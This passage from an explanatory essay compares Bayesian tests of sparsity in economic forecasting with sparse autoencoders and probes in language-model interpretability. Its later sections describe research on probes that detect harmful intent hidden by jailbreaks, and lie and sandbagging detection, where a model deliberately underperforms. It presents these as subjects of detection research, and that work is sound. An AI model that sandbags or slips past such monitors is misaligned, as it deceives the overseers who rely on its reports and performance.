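The court rulings are evidence against their criticism. If the Gaussian slab could not separate useless predictors from useful ones, the noise should have entered the model about as often as the real candidates. It entered in about 20% of the draws, while 106 of the 138 real candidates entered in more than half. The comparison is imperfect because the real candidates overlap heavily and can substitute for one another, which random numbers cannot do. Still, something other than the slab's failure to exclude tiny coefficients must explain why this dataset looks dense.

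### A slab with heavier tails

The original model draws each non-zero coefficient from N(0, σ²γ²). The Student-t slab multiplies that variance by a random λᵢ², drawn separately for each predictor. The degrees of freedom, ν, set how much these scales vary. At ν = 500 the slab is practically Gaussian, and at ν = 4, the lowest value Fava and Lopes tried, its tails are very heavy.

After the change, several predictors of industrial production that had entered the model often under the Gaussian slab entered less than half the time, while others still had high inclusion probabilities. Fava and Lopes note that an economist who trusted this version would find seven relevant predictors and could call the model sparse.

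But that count is not an estimate of q. Most of the 130 candidates were already below 50% under the Gaussian slab, as a q near 0.23 implies. And a predictor below 50% can still contribute. If the other 123 each appeared in 15% of the draws, a typical model would contain about 18 of them on top of the seven.

It is also unclear why the heavier tails reduce inclusion. Fava and Lopes reason that a heavy-tailed slab puts less probability near zero, so including a predictor differs more from excluding it. This is true of two slabs with the same γ². But in their model q and R² determine the slab's variance, and at equal variance the Student-t with ν = 4 has about a third more density at zero than the Gaussian. The explanation must be how the whole posterior shifts, which their experiments do not isolate.

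Their own simulation shows a drawback of the heavier tails. They generated datasets with 68 observations, the same size as the equity premium dataset, using three real predictors and 13 irrelevant ones, and raised the noise in six steps. With the Gaussian slab, the model selected the right three predictors when they explained about half the variance or more. When their share fell to about 28%, it wrongly included two irrelevant predictors more than half the time. With the Student-t slab (ν = 4), the model avoided this mistake but included one of the three real predictors less than half the time. Neither slab is clearly better with this few observations and this much noise.

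Giannone and colleagues' broader simulations show that a Gaussian slab does not necessarily give misleading results when the true coefficients are not Gaussian. The simulations include the case of many tiny coefficients, which Fava and Lopes say the model cannot handle. But they do not show that the answers for the six real datasets would hold under a different slab. Giannone and colleagues address this only in a footnote about their two-Gaussian slab.

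Fava and Lopes switched to a Student-t slab on real data, and this changed which predictors looked relevant in two of the five datasets. This is good evidence that those two results depend on the prior, but weaker evidence that the data are sparse, because the Student-t slab is also an assumption. They write that their paper "does not contradict" the original conclusion, and they agree that nobody should assume sparsity without statistical evidence.

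### Forecasting 21 series at once

Researchers can compare priors by the accuracy of the resulting forecasts, without trusting any one prior. Gruber and Kastner (2023), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, did this with vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict each variable from recent values of all the variables. They used 21 quarterly US series from 1959 to early 2020. With four lags, the model has 1,764 coefficients to estimate from about 240 quarters of data, so the prior matters a great deal.

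Their dense priors belong to the Minnesota family, which dates from the 1980s. A Minnesota prior is Gaussian, and it usually shrinks the effect of a variable's own past less than the effects of other variables. Most of their sparse priors are global-local, a type that includes the well-known horseshoe. In these priors, one overall scale pulls every coefficient towards zero, and a separate scale for each coefficient lets a few stay large.

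Before fitting anything, Gruber and Kastner measured how sparse each prior was. They drew vectors of coefficients from the prior and computed the Hoyer measure, which is 0 when all n entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero:

H = (√n − Σ|φᵢ| / √Σφᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

For vectors of 1,000 coefficients, the Minnesota priors averaged 0.21 and the horseshoe prior averaged 0.89. The Dirichlet-Laplace prior, another global-local prior, averaged 0.51 or 0.99 depending on one setting.

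Fitting the models to the same data did not remove these differences. In the one-lag VAR, the coefficients that link one variable to another had an average sparseness of 0.60 under both Minnesota priors and between 0.75 and 0.82 under the sparser ones. Estimates of the effect of each variable's own latest value differed less. They were dense under every prior, because the data were informative enough there to outweigh the prior. The links between variables are much more numerous, and how sparse a researcher finds them depends heavily on the prior.

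The forecasts did not settle the question either. Gruber and Kastner scored each model by the log of the probability density it gave to the next quarter's outcome, summed over all the quarters, and measured the scores relative to a traditional Minnesota prior with four lags. A Minnesota prior that learned its amount of shrinkage from the data scored 18, and an ordinary horseshoe scored −39. The best score, 54, went to a modified horseshoe with separate overall scales for a variable's own past and for the other variables, at each lag. The gap between the two horseshoes was 93 points, far larger than the gap between the better one and the best dense prior, so how a prior grouped the coefficients mattered at least as much as how sparse it was.

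The ranking also changed over time. Until the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Minnesota prior with learned shrinkage did very well, and the modified horseshoe was the only sparse prior that did about as well. After the crisis, the modified sparse priors did much better than the Minnesota prior.

There is less evidence on differences between variables. Gruber and Kastner scored forecasts of all 21 series together and then of three alone: GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate (the main US policy interest rate). The scores evolved similarly in both cases. The main difference was that a modified Dirichlet-Laplace prior, almost irrelevant for the full set, became the most useful for the three after 2010. That prior is sparse too, so this shows a preference among sparse priors and is not evidence that a dense prior works better for some variables.

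Since no prior was best throughout, they also combined the models by dynamic model averaging. Each quarter, this method multiplies a model's weight by the probability density it gave to the latest outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Older results gradually count for less, and with their discount factor of 0.99, a forecast made ten years ago counts about two-thirds as much as the latest one. The weight moved between the learned Minnesota prior and the modified horseshoe until the end of the 2000s, then almost entirely to another sparse prior from 2010 to 2015. The combined forecast was practically never worse than any single model's, so a forecaster could have done about as well as with the best prior without knowing in advance which one it was.

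Gruber and Kastner's simulations show that a good forecast from a sparse prior is not strong evidence of a sparse economy. With 200 simulated observations and sparse coefficients, the modified horseshoe had an average error of 1.76, against 4.13 for the learned Minnesota prior. With dense coefficients, the Minnesota prior had the lower average error, but only slightly, at 2.00 against 2.10. Because the modified horseshoe loses so little when the coefficients are dense, it could win a forecasting contest whether the economy is sparse or dense.

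An earlier comparison had favoured a dense prior. Cross, Hou and Poon (2020), in *Macroeconomic forecasting with large Bayesian VARs*, tested three global-local priors, including the horseshoe, and found that they did not systematically improve on a learned Minnesota prior. They suggested that macroeconomic data may be dense. Gruber and Kastner's results partly agree, since their ordinary global-local priors did not clearly improve on the learned Minnesota prior either. But Huber and Feldkircher had found in 2019 that global-local priors forecast better than that prior. Gruber and Kastner think the two earlier studies may conflict because they wrote down the model differently. Huber and Feldkircher placed their priors on the ordinary VAR coefficients, while Cross and colleagues placed theirs on the coefficients of a version in which each equation also contains the current values of other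 variables. Converting those coefficients into the ordinary kind multiplies and adds them, which turns independent Gaussian priors into priors with heavy tails. A prior that is dense in one version may therefore not be dense in the other. The two studies also used different data and measures of accuracy, so the cause of the conflict remains uncertain.

### Recoding the predictors

How a researcher codes the variables can have the same effect in an ordinary regression. Suppose an outcome is the same for everyone aged 21 to 40 and higher by a fixed amount for everyone aged 41 to 60. A researcher who uses 21-year-olds as the baseline and gives every other age its own indicator needs 20 non-zero coefficients out of 39. With indicators for "at least 22", "at least 23" and so on, only one coefficient is non-zero. Ordinary least squares makes the same predictions with either coding, but the lasso's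 predictions depend on which one the researcher uses.

In *The Fragility of Sparsity* (2023, revised May 2026), Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard measured how much such choices matter in practice. They studied regressions that estimate the effect of one variable while controlling for many others, using sparse methods to choose the controls. One of their three applications is the abortion and crime study, which supplied the only clearly sparse dataset of the six. Its controls contain redundant columns, and there are about three trillion ways to drop enough of them. With the original choice, the estimated effect of the abortion rate on murder was −0.131, with a standard error of 0.146. Other ways of dropping columns gave estimates from −0.225 to −0.061. Changing the point at which they centred the variables before taking powers widened the range to between −0.338 and 0.128, so even the sign of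 the estimate could change.

They also proved that sparse codings are rare. If a relationship depends on a single control and the set of controls is rotated at random, the probability that the result is even approximately sparse falls roughly as p^(−p/4), where p is the number of controls. For 50 controls, that is below 10⁻²¹. Economists don't choose rotations at random, so this figure is an extreme benchmark. Giannone and colleagues also point out that for any model, one can construct a rotation after the fact that makes it sparse. Asking whether a model is sparse is therefore meaningful only for variables chosen in advance.

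Kolesár and colleagues then developed two tests of sparsity that need no slab. The residual test compares how well the lasso and least squares fit the data. If only a few controls matter, the lasso should fit almost as well as least squares, after allowing for the noise that least squares fits by using every control. The other test compares the lasso and least squares estimates of the effect of interest, which should differ by no more than their precision allows. At least one test rejected sparsity at the 5% level for six of the seven outcomes in the three applications. For five of those six, this held under every recoding the researchers tried.

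The residual test did not reject sparsity in the equation that predicts murder rates (p = 43%), which agrees with the low estimate of q for the crime data. It did reject sparsity in the equation that predicts the abortion rate from the same controls (p = 0.4%), though not under some recodings. A few controls may be enough to forecast murder even if many are needed to separate the effect of abortion from everything related to it. Failing to reject sparsity is only weak evidence for it, because Kolesár and colleagues could not derive how often their tests would detect a dense relationship.

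They expect recoding to matter less for prediction, where errors average out over many cases and a researcher can check the results on new data. The forecasting comparisons in the original study are therefore more reliable than any list of relevant predictors.

Anyone testing for sparsity therefore needs to check how sparse the prior is before it is updated on the data, and whether the answer changes under another reasonable slab. The crime result passes this check because the same predictor dominates under the Gaussian slab and every Student-t version. The industrial production result changes with the slab, so anyone who calls those data sparse or dense should also state which slab they used.

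## What the economic test can and cannot ask of a language model

Checking a sparse result in economics meant examining the prior behind it and trying a different one. To do the same for an SAE, a researcher has to know which part of it acts as the prior and which parts correspond to the predictors and the data. Once the dictionary is fixed, rebuilding a single activation is a regression:

x = Dz + error

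The columns of D are the dictionary directions, and z holds the latent values. An activation from GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, and each coordinate is one observation, just as each month is one observation in the industrial production data.

| Economic study | Sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity to predict, y | Activation to rebuild, x |
| Observations of y | Coordinates of x |
| Candidate predictors | Dictionary directions |
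| Coefficients, β | Latent values on one token, z |
| Noise | Reconstruction error |
| Inclusion probability, q | L0 divided by dictionary size |
| Variance of the slab, σ²γ² | Typical squared size of an active latent |

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the open Qwen3 models, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80 or 160. The target L0 was therefore between about 0.1% and 1% of the dictionary size. By comparison, the most probable q for industrial production in the economic test was 23%.

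That gap is much less informative than it looks. All six economic datasets had fewer candidate predictors than observations, so a predictive model could use every candidate. A dictionary usually has far more directions than an activation has coordinates. If nonnegative combinations of the directions can reach every point in the space, some set of 768 or fewer can rebuild any GPT-2 small activation exactly. Even a code that needs all 768 uses only 1.2% of a dictionary with 65,536 latents. That share also falls by a factor of four from the smaller dictionary to the larger one at the same L0, although the language model is unchanged. Comparing L0 with the number of activation coordinates avoids both problems.

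### A prior that the researcher sets

The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior in an SAE, as it does in the lasso. Latent values cannot be negative, so only the positive half of the Laplace distribution applies, which is an exponential distribution with some mean b. If the reconstruction error is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate, the joint probability of the activation and its latent values is given by

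−log p(x, z) = ‖x − Dz‖²/2σ² + Σ zⱼ/b + M log b + constant

where M is the dictionary size. Multiplying by 2σ² turns the first two terms into the SAE loss, with λ = 2σ²/b. The latent values that minimise the loss are therefore the most probable ones under this prior. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) reaches the same prior from a model of the topics in a document.

The researcher chooses λ before training, whereas the economists estimated q and γ² from the data. Having the SAE learn λ during training would not solve this, because the usual loss leaves out M log b, so training would push λ to zero. Restoring the term would also fail, because the loss would then fall without limit as b shrinks when every latent is zero.

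The solution is to average over all plausible latent values, as the economists' sampling algorithm did with coefficients, instead of taking the single best set. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) does this in sparse coding, the older method on which SAEs build. It uses a spike-and-slab prior with a Laplacian slab, which makes it the closest match to the economic model. The spike has infinite density at zero, so the most probable latent values under this prior are zero whatever the data, a problem that sampling avoids.

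The L1 penalty also combines two effects that the economists separated, since λ determines both how many latents are zero and how much the others shrink. TopK and JumpReLU avoid the shrinkage, but the researcher still chooses the level of sparsity.

Someone who uses an L1 penalty does not necessarily believe in a Laplace prior. Vectors drawn from that prior are not sparse. On the Hoyer measure that Gruber and Kastner applied to economic priors, 1,000 Laplace draws score about 0.30, close to the dense Minnesota priors and far below the horseshoe. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) gives a formula for how much of such a vector its largest entries contain. By that formula, the 80 largest of 16,384 latents would hold only about 10% of the total squared value. Checking how sparse the prior is, as one would in economics, would therefore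 not reveal how sparse the SAE's code will be. *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018) adds that the same L1 formula can approximate the average estimate under a different prior with heavy tails.

The encoder adds further error because it only approximates the most probable values. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) considers sparse signals with two or more active features, compressed into fewer dimensions than there are features. It proves that a single linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity cannot recover all of these signals, even when a slower search could. The L0 of a trained SAE therefore depends partly on what its encoder can compute.

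### Sparse in which basis?

Suppose an outcome depends only on the first principal component of 100 economic indicators, and that this component weights them all equally. The coefficients are a single 1 and 99 zeros in the coordinates of the principal components, but all 100 are 0.1 in the original coordinates. These are the sparse and dense cases of the hundred-coefficient example, here describing the same relationship. A test for sparsity should give a q near 0.01 in the principal component coordinates and near 1 in the original ones.

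Kolesár and colleagues note that a rotation can also turn any relationship into one with equal coefficients. Giannone and colleagues use a similar principal-component example to explain why one must choose the coordinates in advance.

An SAE does not meet this condition, because it learns its dictionary from the activations it has to reconstruct. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls such a dictionary a "data-adaptive basis" and shows that the form of the encoder restricts what the dictionary can capture. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK can handle some curved boundaries, but it assumes that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. A low L0 therefore shows that activations are sparse in one dictionary found by one kind of encoder, not that they are sparse in the coordinates the language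 model uses.

### One set of coefficients or one per token

An economic regression applies the same coefficients to every observation, so a predictor of industrial production with a coefficient of zero is irrelevant in every month from 1960 to 2014. An SAE keeps its dictionary fixed but computes new latent values for each token, so a latent that is zero on most tokens may still matter on the others. A predictor with a coefficient of zero therefore corresponds to a latent that never activates.

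L0 divided by dictionary size is also the average firing rate of the latents. With an L0 of 80 and 16,384 latents, the average latent is active on about one token in 205. That average could come from 80 latents that are always active and 16,304 that never are, or from latents that all fire equally often. The estimate of q for industrial production was similarly ambiguous, but the economists' draws differed because of uncertainty about one fixed set of coefficients, whereas the set of active latents in an SAE changes between tokens because the activations change.

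The usual objective adds up a separate penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that tokens are independent and equally sparse. *Priors in Time* reports evidence against both assumptions. The previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance. In two language models, the number of dimensions the activations occupied rose steadily with position in the text, so a single L0 averages over positions that may need quite different numbers of latents.

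The assumption of independence can change which features an SAE finds. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, using vision models, where each activation describes a small patch of an image. Shuffling the patches leaves the standard loss unchanged. The researchers split each patch's code into a smooth part, which a prior encourages neighbouring patches to share, and a part for local detail. On synthetic data with known concepts, this improved recovery of the concepts in 288 of 300 settings.

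### Many tokens, few numbers per token

A sparse model can improve an economic forecast even when the true model is dense, because estimating fewer coefficients introduces less error. With 130 uncorrelated predictors and 659 months of data, estimation error in least squares adds a fifth or more of the noise variance to the squared forecast error. With five predictors, it would add less than 1%. Dropping the other 125 can therefore improve the forecasts if their effects are small.

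An SAE has little need for sparsity to reduce estimation error when it learns its dictionary, because it has so much training data. He et al. sampled 10 billion tokens and trained on 90% of them. At an L0 of 80, the average latent in the smaller dictionary would be active on 44 million training tokens, although rare latents would be active on far fewer. If a sparse dictionary performs well on new text, lower estimation error is therefore unlikely to be the only reason, as it could be with 68 years of stock returns.

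In an ordinary regression, the prior matters less as observations accumulate. Here, extra tokens improve the dictionary, but they never outweigh the prior on the latent values, because each token adds thousands of new latent values and its activation supplies only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers to determine them. Without some preference among the possible codes, the activation would not determine which latents are active.

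This also limits the results an SAE can produce. Recovering K active features out of N requires on the order of K log(N/K) coordinates, a standard result that O'Neill and colleagues use in their proof. If the unstated constant is one, 80 active features out of 16,384 need about 430 coordinates and 300 need about 1,200. GPT-2 small has 768, enough for the first but not the second. The economists' method could return a q of 1 if the data supported it, but an SAE may be unable to recover a code with several hundred active features even if that code is correct.

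### Reconstruction is not forecasting

The economists judged their models on outcomes that were not among the predictors. But an SAE's encoder receives the same activation it has to reconstruct, which limits what held-out data can show.

In a forecasting regression, an unnecessary predictor adds noise to the forecasts of new observations. Accuracy can therefore peak at an intermediate number of predictors, as it did near 30 for industrial production. By contrast, an extra active latent usually improves the reconstruction of both training and new activations, because the encoder computes new latent values for each activation. Held-out reconstruction can therefore show whether a dictionary works only on its training text, but it cannot show that a code has too many active latents.

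He et al. evaluated on a billion held-out tokens and found that changing L0 between 80 and 160 had only a limited effect on explained variance. When they replaced the language model's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions generally worsened less at the higher L0. Neither measure gives a reason to prefer the sparser code.

*The “Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff” Illusion* describes how an SAE with too low an L0 can reconstruct better by mixing correlated features than by representing each one correctly, so choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction can mean choosing the wrong one.

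A test closer to forecasting would be to hide some coordinates of an activation, infer the latent values from the rest, and predict the hidden coordinates from those values. Unnecessary latents could then make the predictions worse, as unnecessary predictors do in economics.

### One dictionary for millions of activations

The objection that some rotation makes any model sparse applies to a single target. An SAE uses one dictionary for all its activations, and making them all sparse at once is much harder.

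A count of free numbers shows how much more difficult. A dictionary of M unit-length directions in n dimensions has M(n − 1) free numbers. Each activation has n numbers to match, and a code with k active latents contributes k free numbers towards matching them. For N activations without any special structure, exact codes are possible only if

Nn ≤ M(n − 1) + Nk

A dictionary of 16,384 latents, with 80 active at a time, can give exact codes for at most about 18,000 arbitrary activations in 768 dimensions. Choosing which latents are active doesn't change this limit, because there are only finitely many choices. If the same dictionary gave exact codes for millions of activations, those activations would need to have some structure.

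In practice, SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and they can also approximate noise to some extent. The evidence is therefore how much better they do on real activations than on suitable noise. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They first tested several measures of sparsity on synthetic data where the true number of active features was known. The plain count of non-zero latents overstated that number. A better measure, the sparse-coding loss divided by the product of λ and the average size of the largest coefficient, came close to the true number for values below about 20.

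By this measure, the token embeddings of several small language models, including BERT and GPT-2, were much sparser than a standard Gaussian distribution. This supports the view that a shared dictionary can capture real structure. But a standard Gaussian is a weak baseline, because it varies equally in every direction and so has uncorrelated coordinates. A Gaussian with the same correlations as the embeddings would have been a stricter one. Even if the embeddings were sparser than that too, the structure could come from the text rather than from what the model learned.

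### Questions that carry over

Although an ordinary SAE offers no estimate to set beside the economists' q, researchers can still adapt several of the economists' checks.

For a language model, the forecasting contest compares a predictor that uses a few latents with one that uses the whole activation. Both predict something outside the activation, such as the sentiment of a review, on examples not used to fit them. The sparse predictor can do worse in this test, although the dense one can overfit.

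MLP neurons also provide a fixed basis. They exist before anyone trains an SAE, so sparsity in their activity cannot come from the choice of dictionary.

The economists also tried a prior that strongly favoured small models and found clearer patterns of sparsity. The equivalent test for an SAE is to vary L0 and see whether the same features remain. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) notes that most of the literature treats L0 as a neutral choice, but its experiments with synthetic data found that setting L0 too low produces incorrect features.

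The economists found where their method failed by testing it on simulated data with a known answer. Null comparisons can serve a similar purpose for SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines, while *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* replaces the trained language model with a random one.

Two SAEs trained from different random starting points could reach the same L0 and reconstruction error with different dictionaries, much as different sets of variables predicted industrial production equally well. Theorems guarantee a unique dictionary only under certain conditions, so researchers need to compare the learned dictionaries directly.

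Dense signals are another test, since the lasso discarded most of them in the economists' simulations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a similar case for SAEs. In its simplified model, an activation has one stable component along a single direction and a variable component spread over many others. If the stable component has size 0.5 and the variable one has a typical size of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, each of those directions has a typical value of 0.1. A rule that keeps only values above 0.3 retains the stable component and almost none of the rest. The code would usually have one active latent, which would account for only about a fifth of the activation's squared length.

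## Predicting labels from sparse features and from raw activations

Probing is the closest counterpart in language model research to the economists' forecasting contest. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a tweet expresses happiness, from a model's activations. Researchers train it on some texts and test it on others.

A dense probe gives a weight to every coordinate of the activation. It is usually a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, trained with the same penalty on squared weights as ridge regression. A sparse probe runs the activation through the SAE's encoder and uses only a few of the resulting latents. Researchers compare each latent's average value on positive and negative training examples, keep the k latents with the largest differences, and fit a logistic regression to those. k limits how many latents the probe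 can use for the whole task, whereas L0 counts the latents active on each token.

The economists' sparse and dense models used the same predictors, but here one probe takes sparse features as input and the other takes raw activations. A single latent's direction usually has some weight on every coordinate of the activation, so a dense probe can put weight on thousands of coordinates and still detect just one feature.

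### 113 datasets and five conditions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The labels ranged from simple ones, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to harder ones, such as whether one sentence entails another. The researchers took the activation of each text's last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

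The researchers used five baseline methods on raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Comparing the best test score from raw activations with the best from SAE features would favour whichever had more attempts. They therefore used validation data to choose a method for each dataset, first from the five baselines alone and then with SAE probes added, and checked whether adding the probes raised the test score. Validation data would have been misleading when labels were noisy or the text was shifted, so in those cases they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

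They expected SAE probes to help most when data were scarce or unreliable, much as a forecaster with few observations might prefer the lasso.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Nothing, with up to 1,024 training examples | Picked for 14 of 113 datasets, average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
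| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or altered, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

Dictionary size had little effect on the probes, but probes on 128 latents did better than probes on 16, and SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. The economists had similarly got worse forecasts when they averaged only small models.

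Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then made a comparable improvement to the probes on raw activations, using one that learns which tokens to weight most, and the SAE share fell to 8.7%. These percentages represent very few wins. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but the only total up to 60 that fits all three percentages is 46, with 1, 9 and 4 wins.

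Other classification studies have reported better results for SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that these need not conflict with the results above, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, which latents they select, and which classifier and baseline they use.

Two of the datasets show how using a few latents can hurt or help. In one, the label was whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent fit the training data almost perfectly and scored 0.99 on English text. It scored 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because it was narrower than the concept and did not respond to the French phrase.

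The other dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent agreed with the vote more often than a 128-latent probe did, and that probe did considerably better than logistic regression. A probe with few inputs is less able to learn the annotators' mistakes. But the three methods were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the single latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

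### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes could detect when a user wants help to cause harm. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmless prompts out of harmful text, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

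The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on this new text. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on held-out examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new text. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team had expected the sparse probes to transfer better, because a dense probe has more capacity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

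The comparison slightly favoured the dense probe, because the team had used SAE latents to clean the data. One of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that discovery, the dense probe would presumably have learned to use questions to tell the classes apart.

This, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority, though they expected SAEs to remain helpful for debugging.

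### Why a dense probe can win

One possible reason is that the label is spread over many latents. Suppose 400 independent latents each differ between the two classes by a tenth of a standard deviation. A probe on 16 of them would have an AUC of about 0.61, a probe on 128 would have 0.79, and a probe on all 400 would have 0.92. If one latent carried all of that information, it would reach 0.92 alone. How accuracy rises with k, the number of latents in the probe, is therefore more informative than one comparison with a dense probe. For harmful intent, five latents closed most of the gap, so a few latents carried most of the signal the SAE captured.

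The SAE may also have discarded part of the signal. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on SAE reconstructions, which combine all the active latents, so the probes were not limited to k of them. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar kinds of text, but 0.048 lower on new text. With SAEs trained further on chat data, the drop on new text was 0.039. Some of the sparse probes' disadvantage therefore comes from imperfect reconstruction. The loss of signal may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a probe on the reconstruction cannot weight each latent freely, since a latent's weight depends on its direction in the dictionary.

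A third possibility is that the concept is a dense direction, present to some degree in almost every activation, while most other features are sparse. A sparse dictionary might then describe the other features well and this one badly. If a dense probe detected harmful intent better than a probe on sparse features, that would not be evidence of how the model represents apostrophes or Korean text.

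Dense probes can outperform SAEs even when every feature is sparse. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at a time. They scored detection by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most occurrences of a feature and raises few false alarms. Dense probes (logistic regressions on the activations) averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. The comparison favors the probes, which were trained on labels, whereas each SAE had to detect a feature with a single latent and no labels. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features. But since the features were sparse by construction, the probes' higher scores cannot be evidence that the features were dense.

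A perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe either. In online discussion of the DeepMind results, the researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. He considers this separate from whether SAEs find the right concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because it implies that they failed to find the concepts the task needs. Both points are reasonable, and the experiments are good evidence that these SAEs are a poor choice for detecting harmful intent, but much weaker evidence about whether the model's own features are sparse.

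Accurate predictions from a probe on SAE features also wouldn't by themselves show that the features are real structure, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found strong probing accuracy even when parts of the SAE were frozen at random values.

### New tests in 2026

Researchers have since repeated the comparison with new SAE designs, though mostly on language models from 2024 or earlier. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) trained SAEs that learn a linear transformation of the activation before matching it to the dictionary. On the same 113 datasets, using Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs did only marginally better than existing ones. The version with 320 active latents per token did best, ahead of sparser versions with 40, 80 or 160.

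On another set of 36 tasks, their SAEs beat both the existing SAEs and what the paper calls dense activations. But each probe could use only a limited number of SAE latents or, for dense activations, a limited number of coordinates. The result shows that latents are better inputs than individual coordinates when a probe must be small. It doesn't contradict the earlier results in which probes that used the whole activation did better.

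*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that SAE latents and raw activations were about equally good for detecting lies on the larger Gemma-2-27B. This tie is weak evidence if both kinds of probe transfer badly, as dense probes did in the study's tests on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Logistic regression trained on one collection of lies had an average AUC of 0.47 on four others, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained and tested within each dataset, using the model's activations after a follow-up question, had an average AUC of 0.93.

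A probe on a few well-chosen directions can transfer better than a probe on the whole activation. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds of deception, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave a language model examples from the training data, and it selected 19 of the top 100 principal components as capturing a form of deception that would transfer. For lies in reports about insider trading, a probe on those 19 had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the whole activation. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the AUC rose only from 0.61 to 0.66.

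The improvement came from judgments about meaning, which the training labels alone did not supply, rather than from the number of components. The 19 components with the greatest variance did much worse than the judge's choice on both tasks, and choosing components by their weight in the original probe was no better than using all of them. The improvement also did not depend on sparsity per token, since principal components lack it. Marks had argued for a similar test of SAEs, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use.

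### Choosing latents with knockoffs

Choosing latents by their relation to a label creates a multiple-testing problem. If none of 32,768 latents had any relation to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass individual tests at the 5% level. Fava and Lopes checked economic models by adding columns of random numbers to the data and seeing how often the models included them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies Model-X knockoffs, a more systematic version of this idea, to SAE latents.

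A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. Its correlations with the other latents match those of the original, but the researcher generates it without looking at the labels. A latent that has no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide should therefore be indistinguishable from its knockoff. Enkhbayar fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the latents and their knockoffs together, and then compared the two weights for each latent:

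Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|

For an irrelevant latent, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with a W below −t is thus an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have a W above t. The method selects every latent with a W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant latents among those selected, at or below 10%.

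Enkhbayar's task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The latents came from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and he tested only the 512 with the highest average activation. Of these, 129 (25%) passed the threshold, and at most 11 can have had an equally large negative W.

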